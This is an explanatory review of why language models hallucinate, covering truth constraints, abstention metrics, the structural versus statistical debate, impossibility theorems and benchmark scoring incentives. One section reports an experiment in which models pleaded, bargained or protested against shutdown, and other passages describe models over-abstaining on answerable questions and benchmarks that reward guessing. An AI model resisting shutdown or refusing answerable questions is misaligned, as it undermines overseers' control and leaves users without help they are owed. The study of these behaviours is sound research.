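# Truth-Constrained Language Models and Minimal Grounding as Remedies for Hallucination

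## What is hallucination, and what would a truth constraint be?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A hallucination is a fluent statement, presented as fact, that is false or has no support in the evidence available to the system. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an advanced open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

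Researchers have proposed two broad remedies for hallucination. One would change the system so that it states only what it can support and otherwise answers "I don't know". The other would give the model some minimal connection to the world its words describe. People use "grounding" for both, which causes a lot of confusion.

### How a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A simple procedure then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until it produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

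A model completing the sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in" might give 80% probability to 1932, the correct year, and 12% to 1923, the year construction began. These numbers are invented, and they treat a year as one token. If the system picks each token by a weighted random draw, without looking anything up at any step, about one run in eight will produce 1923, in a sentence as fluent and confident as the correct one.

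Developers set those probabilities in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. They minimise the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. This quantity doesn't measure truth, so training on a page that gives a date makes the model more likely to produce that date, whether it is right or wrong. The model can still learn the right year for the bridge because people who write about it mostly get the year right. Obscure facts lack this help, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

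In post-training, developers train the model further, typically using example conversations and ratings of its answers by people or other models. Answers like the highly rated ones become more probable. Kalai and colleagues cite several such methods that have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But a rater can reward a convincing falsehood, and many tests of models favour guessing because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank.

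A model may still contain information about what is true. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answers were accurate. But the ordinary loop has no rule for withholding an answer when that activity indicates the answer is likely to be wrong.

### Contradicting the input and contradicting the world

Researchers call a hallucination *intrinsic* when it contradicts what the user supplied. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots from early 2025 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The word is in the question and has one D, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten separate attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

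*Extrinsic* hallucinations contradict the training data or the outside world. The same researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Without searching the web, each chatbot gave a different title and year, all of them wrong.

A checker can catch an intrinsic error using only the conversation, but to catch an extrinsic error it needs an outside source, which someone has to choose. An answer can also pass one check and fail the other. A summary of a mistaken newspaper article can agree with the article and still be false.

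If a model picks a birthday at random and gets it right, the statement is true but unsupported, so it is still a hallucination by the definition above. A test that compares answers with a key will count it as correct. Most published hallucination rates for factual questions therefore include false statements but not unsupported true ones.

### Two senses of grounding

A claim has evidential grounding if it is supported by identifiable evidence, such as a document, a database entry or a proof. The claim that the bridge opened in 1932 has evidential grounding if the system can produce, say, a newspaper report of the opening that gives the date.

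Referential grounding is the connection between words and the things in the world they refer to. A child who has peeled oranges connects the word "orange" with the weight and smell of the fruit. A model trained only on text has learned how "orange" relates to other words, such as "peel", "juice" and "fruit". Researchers disagree about whether those relations are enough to make the model's word "orange" refer to oranges.

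A speaker or system can have evidence for a claim without a grasp of what its words refer to, or the reverse. A program that copies opening dates from an official register has excellent evidence for each date, though it has never had contact with a bridge. An engineer who has maintained a bridge for years certainly knows what the word refers to, but may have no evidence for the opening year he gives. So adding citations may do nothing for reference, and a robot with cameras may be no better than a chatbot at getting dates right.

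Evidential grounding is also different from truth. The start-up Oumi, working for the New York Times, tested the AI answers that Google shows above its search results on 4,326 searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the answers were correct when Google used its Gemini 2 model and 91% after the move to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose linked pages did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, which made correct answers harder to verify. Oumi used an AI checker that can make mistakes, and Google disputes the study, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

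A cited source can exist and still not support the claim. HalluHard, a benchmark from Swiss and German researchers, scores these two things separately. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that, on the benchmark's research questions, web search cut the rate of bad references for Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic has since replaced, from 38.6% to 7%. The rate of claims that went beyond their source fell from 83.9% but was still 29.5%.

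### Where a truth constraint can act

A truth constraint is any mechanism that tests whether a claim is true or supported and uses the result, along with the claim's probability as text, to determine whether the model outputs it. Engineers can add one in at least five places, and the question about the bridge shows how these options differ.

The earliest place to apply a truth constraint is the reward in training. Developers can give the model the most reward for the correct year, "1932", less for "I don't know", and the least for a wrong year. Nothing checks the answer when a user later asks the question, so the constraint affects it only through the tendency to answer or abstain that the model learned in training.

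Before a model draws each token, constrained decoding blocks every token that would lead outside a permitted set. For example, a program can block any opening year that a register of bridges does not list for the bridge being described. If the register does not list 1923, the model cannot write "Opened in 1923". But if the register has the wrong year, the model can write only that year.

Another option is to change where facts are stored. In an ordinary model, they are spread across billions of weights, which makes them hard to inspect or correct. Developers can instead keep them in an explicit store, such as a knowledge graph, which records each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, e.g. (Sydney Harbour Bridge, opened in, 1932). To say when the bridge opened, the system takes the date from the triple, and it abstains if there is no such triple.

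An output gate checks a model's draft without changing how the model writes it. One component splits the draft into separate statements, a step called claim extraction, and another tests each statement. The gate then either releases the answer or replaces it with an abstention. The Licensing Oracle, which compares claims with a knowledge graph, is an output gate.

Finally, the system could have a separate world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. The system would use it to predict what follows from a state or an action, then compare the drafted answer with that prediction. This suits questions that no register covers, such as whether a stack of crates will topple if someone pulls out the bottom one, but it is not much use for checking the opening date of a bridge.

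Each of these needs something to test against, and support is usually easier to test than truth. A program can compare a sentence about the bridge with a register, but it would need a camera or other instrument to compare the sentence with the bridge itself. Many facts, such as the opening date, can't be observed by inspecting the bridge.

### Counting errors and abstentions

Suppose system A answers 100 questions, 89 correctly and 11 wrongly. System B gives the same 89 correct answers and abstains on the other 11. *Accuracy*, the share of all questions answered correctly, is 89% for both.

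A user who trusts A comes away with 11 false beliefs and no way to tell them from the 89 true ones. A user who trusts B knows which 11 questions are still unanswered and can look them up. If the questions are about drug doses, B is clearly the safer system.

*Coverage*, the share of questions that a system answers rather than abstains on, is 100% for A and 89% for B. The *hallucination rate* has more than one definition. In *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) divide the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not fully correct, which includes wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. By that formula A's rate is 100%, because it gave a false answer whenever it lacked the right one. As a share of all questions, A's errors are only 11%. A headline figure could be either of these,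 so readers should check which one it is.

*Abstention precision* is the share of abstentions that were warranted, either because the system would have answered wrongly or because the question had no answer. If B would have failed on all 11 of the questions it abstained on, its abstention precision is 100%. A more cautious system C, with the same knowledge as B, abstains on those 11 questions and on 19 that it would have answered correctly. A fourth system, D, abstains on every question.

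| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Coverage | Hallucination rate | Abstention precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 11 | 0 | 89% | 100% | 100% | – |
| B | 89 | 0 | 11 | 89% | 89% | 0% | 100% |
| C | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 70% | 0% | 37% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

D never hallucinates and is useless. A low hallucination rate means very little until you also know the coverage.

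Combining the results into a single score does not solve this problem. Jackson and colleagues subtract the number of wrong answers from the number of correct ones, divide by the number of questions and multiply by 100. B scores 89, A 78, C 70 and D zero. Only three of the 36 models they had tested at publication scored above zero, so a system like D would have ranked fourth. The order of A and C also depends on the penalty. If a wrong answer subtracts two points instead of one, A drops to 67 and falls behind C. How bad a false answer is compared with no answer depends on what people use the system for.

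Real models show the same patterns. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a knowledge graph, two small older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, behaved much like A and B. Each gave acceptable descriptions for 38.80% of the items, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more often. GPT-5-Mini declined to answer about half of the questions on the same benchmark.

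Too much caution is common as well. *PhantomBench* (2026) contains questions about concepts that do not exist, where abstaining is always right. Models that abstained often on these questions also tended to abstain relatively often on concepts that do exist, so part of their good score came from a general tendency to abstain. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested an abstention system on 50 questions. In that test, two older OpenAI models never answered when they should have abstained, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

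### How often leading models still answer wrongly

The newest benchmark that separates errors from abstentions is version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, from October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, revised faulty ones, and added new ones. The benchmark now has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and models answer them without web search or other tools. The questions are deliberately hard, so the results do not show how often everyday answers are wrong.

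Hallucination rates vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on 28 October, reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This means that when Opus 5.5 and Astra did not give the right answer, they gave a wrong one half the time. The published scores also imply that Opus 5.5 gives more right answers than either Gemini model, but also more wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, it gets about 65 right and 17 wrong, compared with about 58 right and 5 wrong for Carbon and 48 right and 2 wrong for Argon. At that date Google had released the two Gemini models only to selected users.

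## Is hallucination built into the transformer?

Most leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. If hallucination comes from this design, better data and rewards can reduce but never eliminate it. A truth constraint would then have to come from a new design or from outside the model. If hallucination comes from how developers train and score models, they may be able to remove most of it and keep the transformer.

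In September 2025, Ackermann and Emanuilov argued in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* that the transformer's design causes hallucination. They called for "truth-constrained" architectures, which could verify a claim, defer it or decline to make it. The same month, Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, blamed the way models are trained and scored. Other researchers have published proofs that hallucination is inevitable, but these proofs depend heavily on their assumptions.

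### The structural argument

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates the vectors through self-attention. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It then compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the matches into weights, and uses the weights to mix the other tokens' values into the token's own vector. In "the bridge closed because it was rusty", this can add information from "bridge" to the vector for "it". The network repeats this process through many layers before it computes the probabilities for the next token.

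Ackermann and Emanuilov point out that tokens connect only to other tokens at every stage. They call the transformer a "coherence engine" because everything about it favours coherent text. It always adds another token, and attention favours tokens that fit the earlier ones. Pretraining rewards resemblance to human writing, and post-training rewards complete answers over hesitant ones. None of these mechanisms tests whether a sentence is true. They argue that a transformer, unlike a person, cannot stop when it runs out of knowledge.

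They describe the resulting space of meanings as "flat". In their example, a user tells a model that Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy. Both names often appear near words about astronomy and philosophy, so the model can write a smooth essay on the subject. A person would rule the essay out before starting because Galileo lived some nineteen centuries after Aristotle, but nothing in a flat space rules it out.

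Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that newer models are less likely to make this mistake. They attribute the improvement to "scaffolds" around the transformer, such as retrieval and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. But reinforcement learning changes the transformer's own weights without changing its architecture. If it stops a model from describing Galileo as Aristotle's teacher, then the architecture did not make that error unavoidable. They also note that the same model often gives the right dates for both men when asked directly, so it contains the chronology but doesn't apply it.

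### Heidegger's terms and the predicted failures

Ackermann and Emanuilov borrow terms from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger to describe what a transformer lacks. Heidegger used *world* to mean the web of uses and purposes in which things make sense to us, rather than a collection of objects. A carpenter, for example, treats a hammer as something for building, and only rarely as a handle with a head on it. *Disclosure* is the way things show up as meaningful within that web.

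*Temporality* means that we understand things as having a past, a present and a future. *Mood* is the way a situation strikes us, e.g. as threatening or sad, which affects what we notice in it. *Care* means that things matter to us, so our understanding always has some concern behind it. *Thrownness* means that we find ourselves in a time, place and culture we did not choose.

They derive two kinds of hallucination from this. An *ontological* hallucination violates one of these structures, as the Aristotle essay violates temporality. A *residual reasoning* hallucination happens when a model imitates reasoning by reusing traces of human reasoning in its training text. The model gets "if you heat ice, it melts" right because people often write that, but it may fail when the causal chain is unusual. For example, they say models often fail to explain why a TV would not turn on after someone spilled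 coffee on the remote control, but they name no model and give no counts.

They also predict a type of failure for each of six missing structures and propose a way to test for it:

| Missing structure | Predicted failure | Example | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporality | Anachronisms and scrambled events | Aristotle studies under Galileo | Putting historical events in order |
| Mood | A tone that breaks | Trivia interrupts a melancholy scene | Keeping one emotional tone over a long text |
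| Affordances (what objects are good for) | Absurd uses of objects | Sunscreen for heavy rain | Choosing a tool for a task |
| Referential totality (how things relate to each other) | Mixed-up relations | A flashlight moves to where the batteries are | Tracking objects over several sentences |
| Thrownness | Views that don't fit the time or culture | An East Berliner praises capitalism | Prompts set in a specific historical situation |
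| Disclosure | Invented "facts" that sound plausible | Wrong discoveries for Marie Curie | Telling fact from fiction in adversarial prompts |

Ackermann and Emanuilov say the table is falsifiable, because a systematic test could find that errors do not cluster in these places. The first five rows make fairly specific predictions. But the last row covers invented facts that sound plausible, which describes nearly any false statement. With that row included, it is hard to think of a factual error that would count against the theory.

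### The case studies and the shutdown test

Their first evidence is seven prompts with one output each, which they attribute to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They don't say how many times they ran each prompt or which outputs they left out. According to one output, Marie Curie discovered nuclear fission in 1950. Another prompt places a flashlight in a drawer and batteries on a shelf, and the output puts the flashlight on the shelf.

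Those two are hallucinations. The other five prompts are openings of stories for the model to continue, so the outputs are not really statements of fact. In one, a man who forgot his umbrella reaches for sunscreen because the forecast is for heavy rain, which is silly. In another, a man picks up a vacuum cleaner and goes to the opera. In a third, John meets Sarah at the station and gives her an assignment she had requested by email. This is an ordinary sentence, but Ackermann and Emanuilov call it socially inappropriate and use it as an example of missing "being-with", Heidegger's term for living among other people. Their table has no row for being-with.

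Ackermann and Emanuilov describe the seven outputs as illustrations of a theory. The outputs can't show how often such errors occur, or that errors cluster at the predicted boundaries, since each example was included to illustrate a category.

The second piece of evidence is an experiment on twelve models from several families, including GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Mixtral. Each model received three versions of a message about being shut down. One was neutral, one began with a fictional history of the model's reasoning, and one began with a reminder that the model has no self, goals or continuity. Ten trials of each version per model produced 360 outputs, which a program scored for signs of self-preservation, such as pleading, bargaining and protest.

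The fictional history raised the score in ten of the twelve models, most in Qwen3-32b (by 0.60) and GPT-OSS-120b (by 0.50). The reminder lowered it in most models. Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that the models were recombining human talk about survival, and that the longer prompt increased the pressure to stay coherent with it. This is a reasonable explanation of why a chatbot might plead for its life.

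However, the experiment did not measure factual error. A model that goes along with a fictional history may still get every birthday right. The result also shows that a few sentences in the prompt can increase or reduce the behaviour, which would be strange if the architecture fixed it. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that post-training and safety filters may account for some of the differences between models.

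Neither study includes a non-transformer system. To test whether the transformer architecture causes hallucination, someone would have to train a transformer and a different kind of network on the same text, with the same rewards, and compare their errors.

### The statistical account

Kalai and colleagues start by observing that, to write only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to tell them from invalid ones. Where it can't, it will make errors.

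To make this exact, they divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| for the number of statements in each. Then they imagine a quiz. Half of its items are valid statements, which appear as often as they do in real text, and half are errors picked at random. The question each time is "is this valid?". Any language model can take the quiz: its answer counts as "yes" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, and as "no" otherwise. They prove that

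error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is the share of the model's outputs that are errors. The misclassification rate is the share of quiz items the model gets wrong. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration.

The 2 comes from errors that the model wrongly accepts. Each such error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the quiz, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

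The model can also wrongly reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected statements make up 20% of real text, and therefore 10% of the quiz. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of its own output also consists of statements to which it gives a low probability. Very little of that output can be valid, because it contains at most |*V*| different valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. Together they account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's output, so the rest of the 20% must be errors.

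Calibration here means that the statements above the 1/|*E*| line have the same total probability under the model as in real text, and *δ* is the difference between the two totals. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. If the model's total were too high or too low, scaling all the probabilities above the line by one factor would lower the training loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum.

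A question about a person's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.5%. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears there only once. Alan Turing found that the share of items that appear only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays are not in the training data.

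A base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, imitates real text. It therefore states birthdays for these people as often as real text does and gets the date right one time in 365, so its error rate is almost exactly 20%. The errors need not be about the people who appeared once, because the model may have memorised their birthdays. Those people are counted only to estimate how many others are missing.

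The 20% figure is a slight simplification. The full theorem, which holds with at least 99% probability, also subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about 20%, so the minimum for calibrated models in general cannot be much higher.

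The proof uses only the probabilities that a model assigns to whole responses. It does not depend on attention or next-token prediction, so it would also apply to future designs that are very different from the transformer.

A model that always says "I don't know" never makes an error. It escapes the bound because its output no longer resembles its training text, which makes its *δ* large. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful exception, a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and abstains on everything else. On their account, hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Post-training can move a model away from imitation, but hallucination often persists because most tests give no credit for abstaining.

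### Where the architecture does matter

Under the statistical account, a poor architecture can still cause errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the two before it. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of..." with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of..." with "his mind", but in both cases it uses only the words "out of" to predict the next word. If the two prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

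A transformer can look back to "she", so it doesn't have this limitation, though it may have others. As the previous section mentioned, DeepSeek-V3 could not count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", perhaps partly because it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. R1 is also a transformer, so this failure could be fixed without changing the architecture.

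### A world that contradicts every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) sets out to prove that no computable model can avoid hallucination. The paper treats a model as any program that always produces an output, and a "world" as a function *f* that gives exactly one correct output for each input.

The argument starts with a list of models and a list of all possible inputs. It then constructs a world in which the correct output for the first input differs from the first model's output, the correct output for the second input differs from the second model's output, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct output for each input must also differ from the outputs of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because the pairs of models and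 inputs it uses run diagonally through a table with models as rows and inputs as columns.

The proof depends on choosing the world after the models are fixed. It gives no reason to think that the real world resembles the one it constructs. It is also not evidence against transformers in particular, since *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies the same argument to recurrent networks and state-space models, which are rival designs.

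Requiring a single correct output is unrealistic, since people can phrase most answers in many ways. Suzuki, He and colleagues, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), allow a set of acceptable outputs for each input and still find infinitely many errors. These errors can be harmless, because a model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would have infinitely many possible errors that nobody would notice. They argue that, with enough good data and suitable algorithms, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes.

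Under the formal definition of Xu and colleagues, answering "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever *f* gives some other output. But they concede in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. If it answers even one question from outside its training data, though, they can construct a world in which that answer is wrong. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) is stricter. It gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate, and counts silence or refusal as a failure of the task, although a refusal is not a false statement.

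An outside checker helps if it has information about *f* that the training examples lack. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem for individual models does not apply to a model with access to external knowledge, though they are unsure how well such systems would scale. Using a second language model as the checker would not be enough, because the two models together form one larger program, and the same construction works against it.

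Xu and colleagues also identify some real tasks that are too hard for a fast program. One is listing every string of length *n* made from two characters. For *n* = 100 there are more than 10³⁰ strings, so no model will ever finish the list, though it could easily generate a reply explaining that the list is too long to finish.

### Calibrated models and facts that appear once

The birthday result grew out of an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They consider arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich where last Tuesday. They prove that a calibrated model hallucinates on these facts at a rate close to the share that appear only once in the training data. If half of all posts about lunch report a fact that appears only once, about half of the model's statements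 about lunch should be false.

This result depends on the model being calibrated, and the title is easy to misread because "calibrated" usually describes confidence. In ordinary use, a calibrated speaker is right 70% of the time when she claims to be 70% sure. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if it generates each piece of information about as often as it occurs in natural text. A chatbot that admits ignorance whenever it is unsure could have perfectly accurate confidence and still be badly calibrated in their sense.

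They also need false possibilities to greatly outnumber facts, and a "regularity" assumption, which roughly means that no unseen fact is far more likely to be true than the others. False possibilities greatly outnumber facts for lunches and birthdays, but not for yes-or-no questions.

The theorem does not cover all the errors that models make. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times in the training data, and arithmetic follows rules. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about either, so invented references must have another cause, such as too little capacity to store them all. They deny that hallucination is inevitable. Post-training can reduce it, though it makes the model somewhat less calibrated, and they think a system could also consult a database of facts when it writes, even one built entirely from its training data.

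### Validity against breadth

Another group of theorems covers how much a system can say without ever saying anything false. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes a game in which an opponent secretly picks a "language" (any set of strings) from a list of candidates and reveals its members one at a time. An algorithm has to produce new strings that, from some point on, all belong to that language. For hallucination, one can think of the language as the set of all true statements.

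Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can always succeed at this, even when it can never work out which language the opponent picked. It does so by being cautious. If the examples so far are 4, 8 and 12, the secret set might be the even numbers or the multiples of four. Saying only multiples of four is safe in both cases, but it leaves out half of the even numbers. If the set is the even numbers, a 2 or a 6 must eventually appear and rule out the multiples of four. With some lists of candidates, no number of examples is enough to identify the language, and the cautious algorithm may end up generating only a very narrow part of it.

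Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), show that for those lists no algorithm in a large class can be both valid and broad, where "broad" means able to produce everything in the language. The class includes every algorithm for which a program can decide whether the algorithm can output a given string. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) shows the same conflict for all the formal definitions of breadth in earlier work.

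This result depends on how much breadth one demands. According to *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), an algorithm can stay valid and still cover a positive fraction of the language. Researchers are still studying how large that fraction can be, for example in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026).

The theorems allow a system to abstain so that it never outputs a false statement, as long as it also leaves some true ones out. Many users would accept that loss of coverage. A checker might avoid the problem altogether, because it could identify invalid strings, while the algorithm in the game receives only examples of valid ones. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* leaves for future work the question of what extra information would make both validity and breadth possible.

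### The open world

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (October 2025) objects to several of these arguments and offers his own. He points out that real models have inputs and outputs of limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a model could in theory memorise every correct answer. The number is enormous, though, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words.

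His own argument is about generalisation, which means applying past experience to new cases. He separates *false memorisation*, where a model contradicts facts in its training data, from *false generalisation*, where it wrongly extends a pattern to a new case. Developers can in principle correct every false memorisation. But in an open world, where the future may differ from the past and new tasks keep appearing, no finite amount of experience guarantees that a model will generalise correctly. Bertrand Russell's turkey is an example of this problem, since it is fed every morning and so expects to be fed on the day the farmer kills it.

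The argument depends on the assumption that the system has to generalise. Xu agrees that many supposedly inevitable errors disappear if the model answers "I don't know". He rejects this as a general solution because a machine that knows 1 + 1 = 2 and *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if no record contains it. This is a good reason not to want a system that only repeats its records, but it does not show that such a system would hallucinate.

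His stronger argument is that a model trained to detect errors must also generalise and will therefore sometimes fail on new cases, so using one as a checker only moves the problem. This applies to any learned checker, but not in the same way to a program that looks up a date in a register. The register can be out of date or incomplete, but the program doesn't extrapolate. Humans also make mistakes when they generalise, so the argument isn't specific to transformers, or even to computers.

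### "Incentives or Ontology?"

In December 2025, Ackermann and Emanuilov replied to OpenAI with a defense of the structural view, *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that it makes no sense to say a transformer "guesses" when it should abstain, because guessing implies an alternative and a transformer only ever computes the next token. In their view, its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, and nothing in it corresponds to knowing or not knowing.

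They therefore argue that a model trained to say "I don't know" has only learned another text pattern. Questions similar to those in its abstention training will trigger the pattern, but it will keep inventing answers to other questions, whatever rewards its developers use. They conclude that reliable abstention has to come from outside the model, and cite their Licensing Oracle, the output gate mentioned earlier, which let no false answers through in tests on rivers and philosophers.

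"I don't know" is a text pattern, but so is "1932", and an abstention can be warranted just as a date can be correct. The important test is whether the model abstains on the right questions, which researchers can measure. The internal signals mentioned earlier, which help predict whether an answer is accurate, are also hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing in a transformer corresponds to not knowing.

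There is also evidence against the claim about probabilities. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and found it well calibrated, meaning that options it gave a certain probability were correct about that often. Frequency in text is not the same as truth, but the two go together often enough to make the probabilities informative, at least on that test. Reinforcement learning then made the calibration worse, which suggests that training can damage a useful signal. Kalai and colleagues make a similar claim.

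Ackermann and Emanuilov also oversimplify their opponents' view. Kalai and colleagues blame incentives for the hallucinations that survive post-training, but they trace the original errors to pretraining. Their proof of this assumes only that the model assigns probabilities, not that it has beliefs or self-knowledge. Both sides therefore expect a model to make things up if it has only learned to imitate text.

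The success of the Licensing Oracle shows that an outside checker can be sufficient in areas where it has the facts, but not that one is necessary. Ackermann and Emanuilov say that their transformer kept giving false answers after prompting and fine-tuning, but this is evidence only about the methods they tried. In September they had themselves recommended research on training objectives that reward a model for abstaining. Even if they meant this for new architectures, they would still need to show why the same training must fail in a transformer.

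Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that learned abstention isn't guaranteed to work. A model may abstain correctly on a thousand unfamiliar questions and invent an answer to the next, and testing cannot rule this out. The non-hallucinating system that Kalai and colleagues describe, with its database and calculator, is much closer to the hybrid that Ackermann and Emanuilov want than to an ordinary chatbot. For a medical database, a guarantee against hallucination may be worth a large loss of coverage. For most other uses, it matters more how often a trained model abstains when it should.

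## Can a language model learn to abstain when it does not know?

To abstain well, a model needs an incentive to abstain and a way to estimate which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Most tests that developers use to compare models provide no such incentive, because they score a blank answer the same as a mistake.

### Why guessing pays

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini gets 20.6% of them right and 76.8% wrong, and abstains on the other 2.6%. GPT-5-mini, a later model from the same company, gets 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstains on 63.2%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but it makes more than three times as many errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to show what is wrong with accuracy as a headline score. Their article, published in *Nature*,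 is the later version of their 2025 paper.

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero. Some guess always has a *p* above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

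Giving models more knowledge or a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Some questions have no answer that anyone can find, such as the birthday of a person who never published it, and guessing on those questions still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade responses to real user chats on a ten-point scale. A response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with some issues, such as hallucinations, gets 5 or 6, so an honest abstention can score lower than a response that contains hallucinations.

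They argue that developers use these scores to choose data, architectures and training methods, and so end up favoring models that guess. This is plausible, but their evidence is a review of benchmarks and an experiment, not a record of how developers made these choices.

### The confidence target

The obvious fix is to penalise errors. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose to choose a confidence target *t*, between 0 and 1, and to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for an error. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to earn

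*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. So answering beats abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

With *t* = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2; the *Nature* version has 3.) If a model is 80% likely to be right, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. A target of 0.5 makes the penalty 1, and a target of 0.9 makes it 9. At *t* = 0 there is no penalty, and the score is ordinary accuracy.

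A test can create the same incentive without negative marks. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns *t* and an error earns 0, then at *t* = 0.75 it makes sense to guess only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be correct.

Some Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers. Students know the penalty and decide how much to guess. Kalai and colleagues want to give models the same information by writing the scoring rule into each question's prompt, which they call an "open rubric". The right penalty depends on the situation, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can be best under every penalty, because it can guess more when the penalty is lower.

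They would also rather change popular benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, than write new ones for hallucination. A developer can ignore a poor score on a hallucination test if its model leads on everything else.

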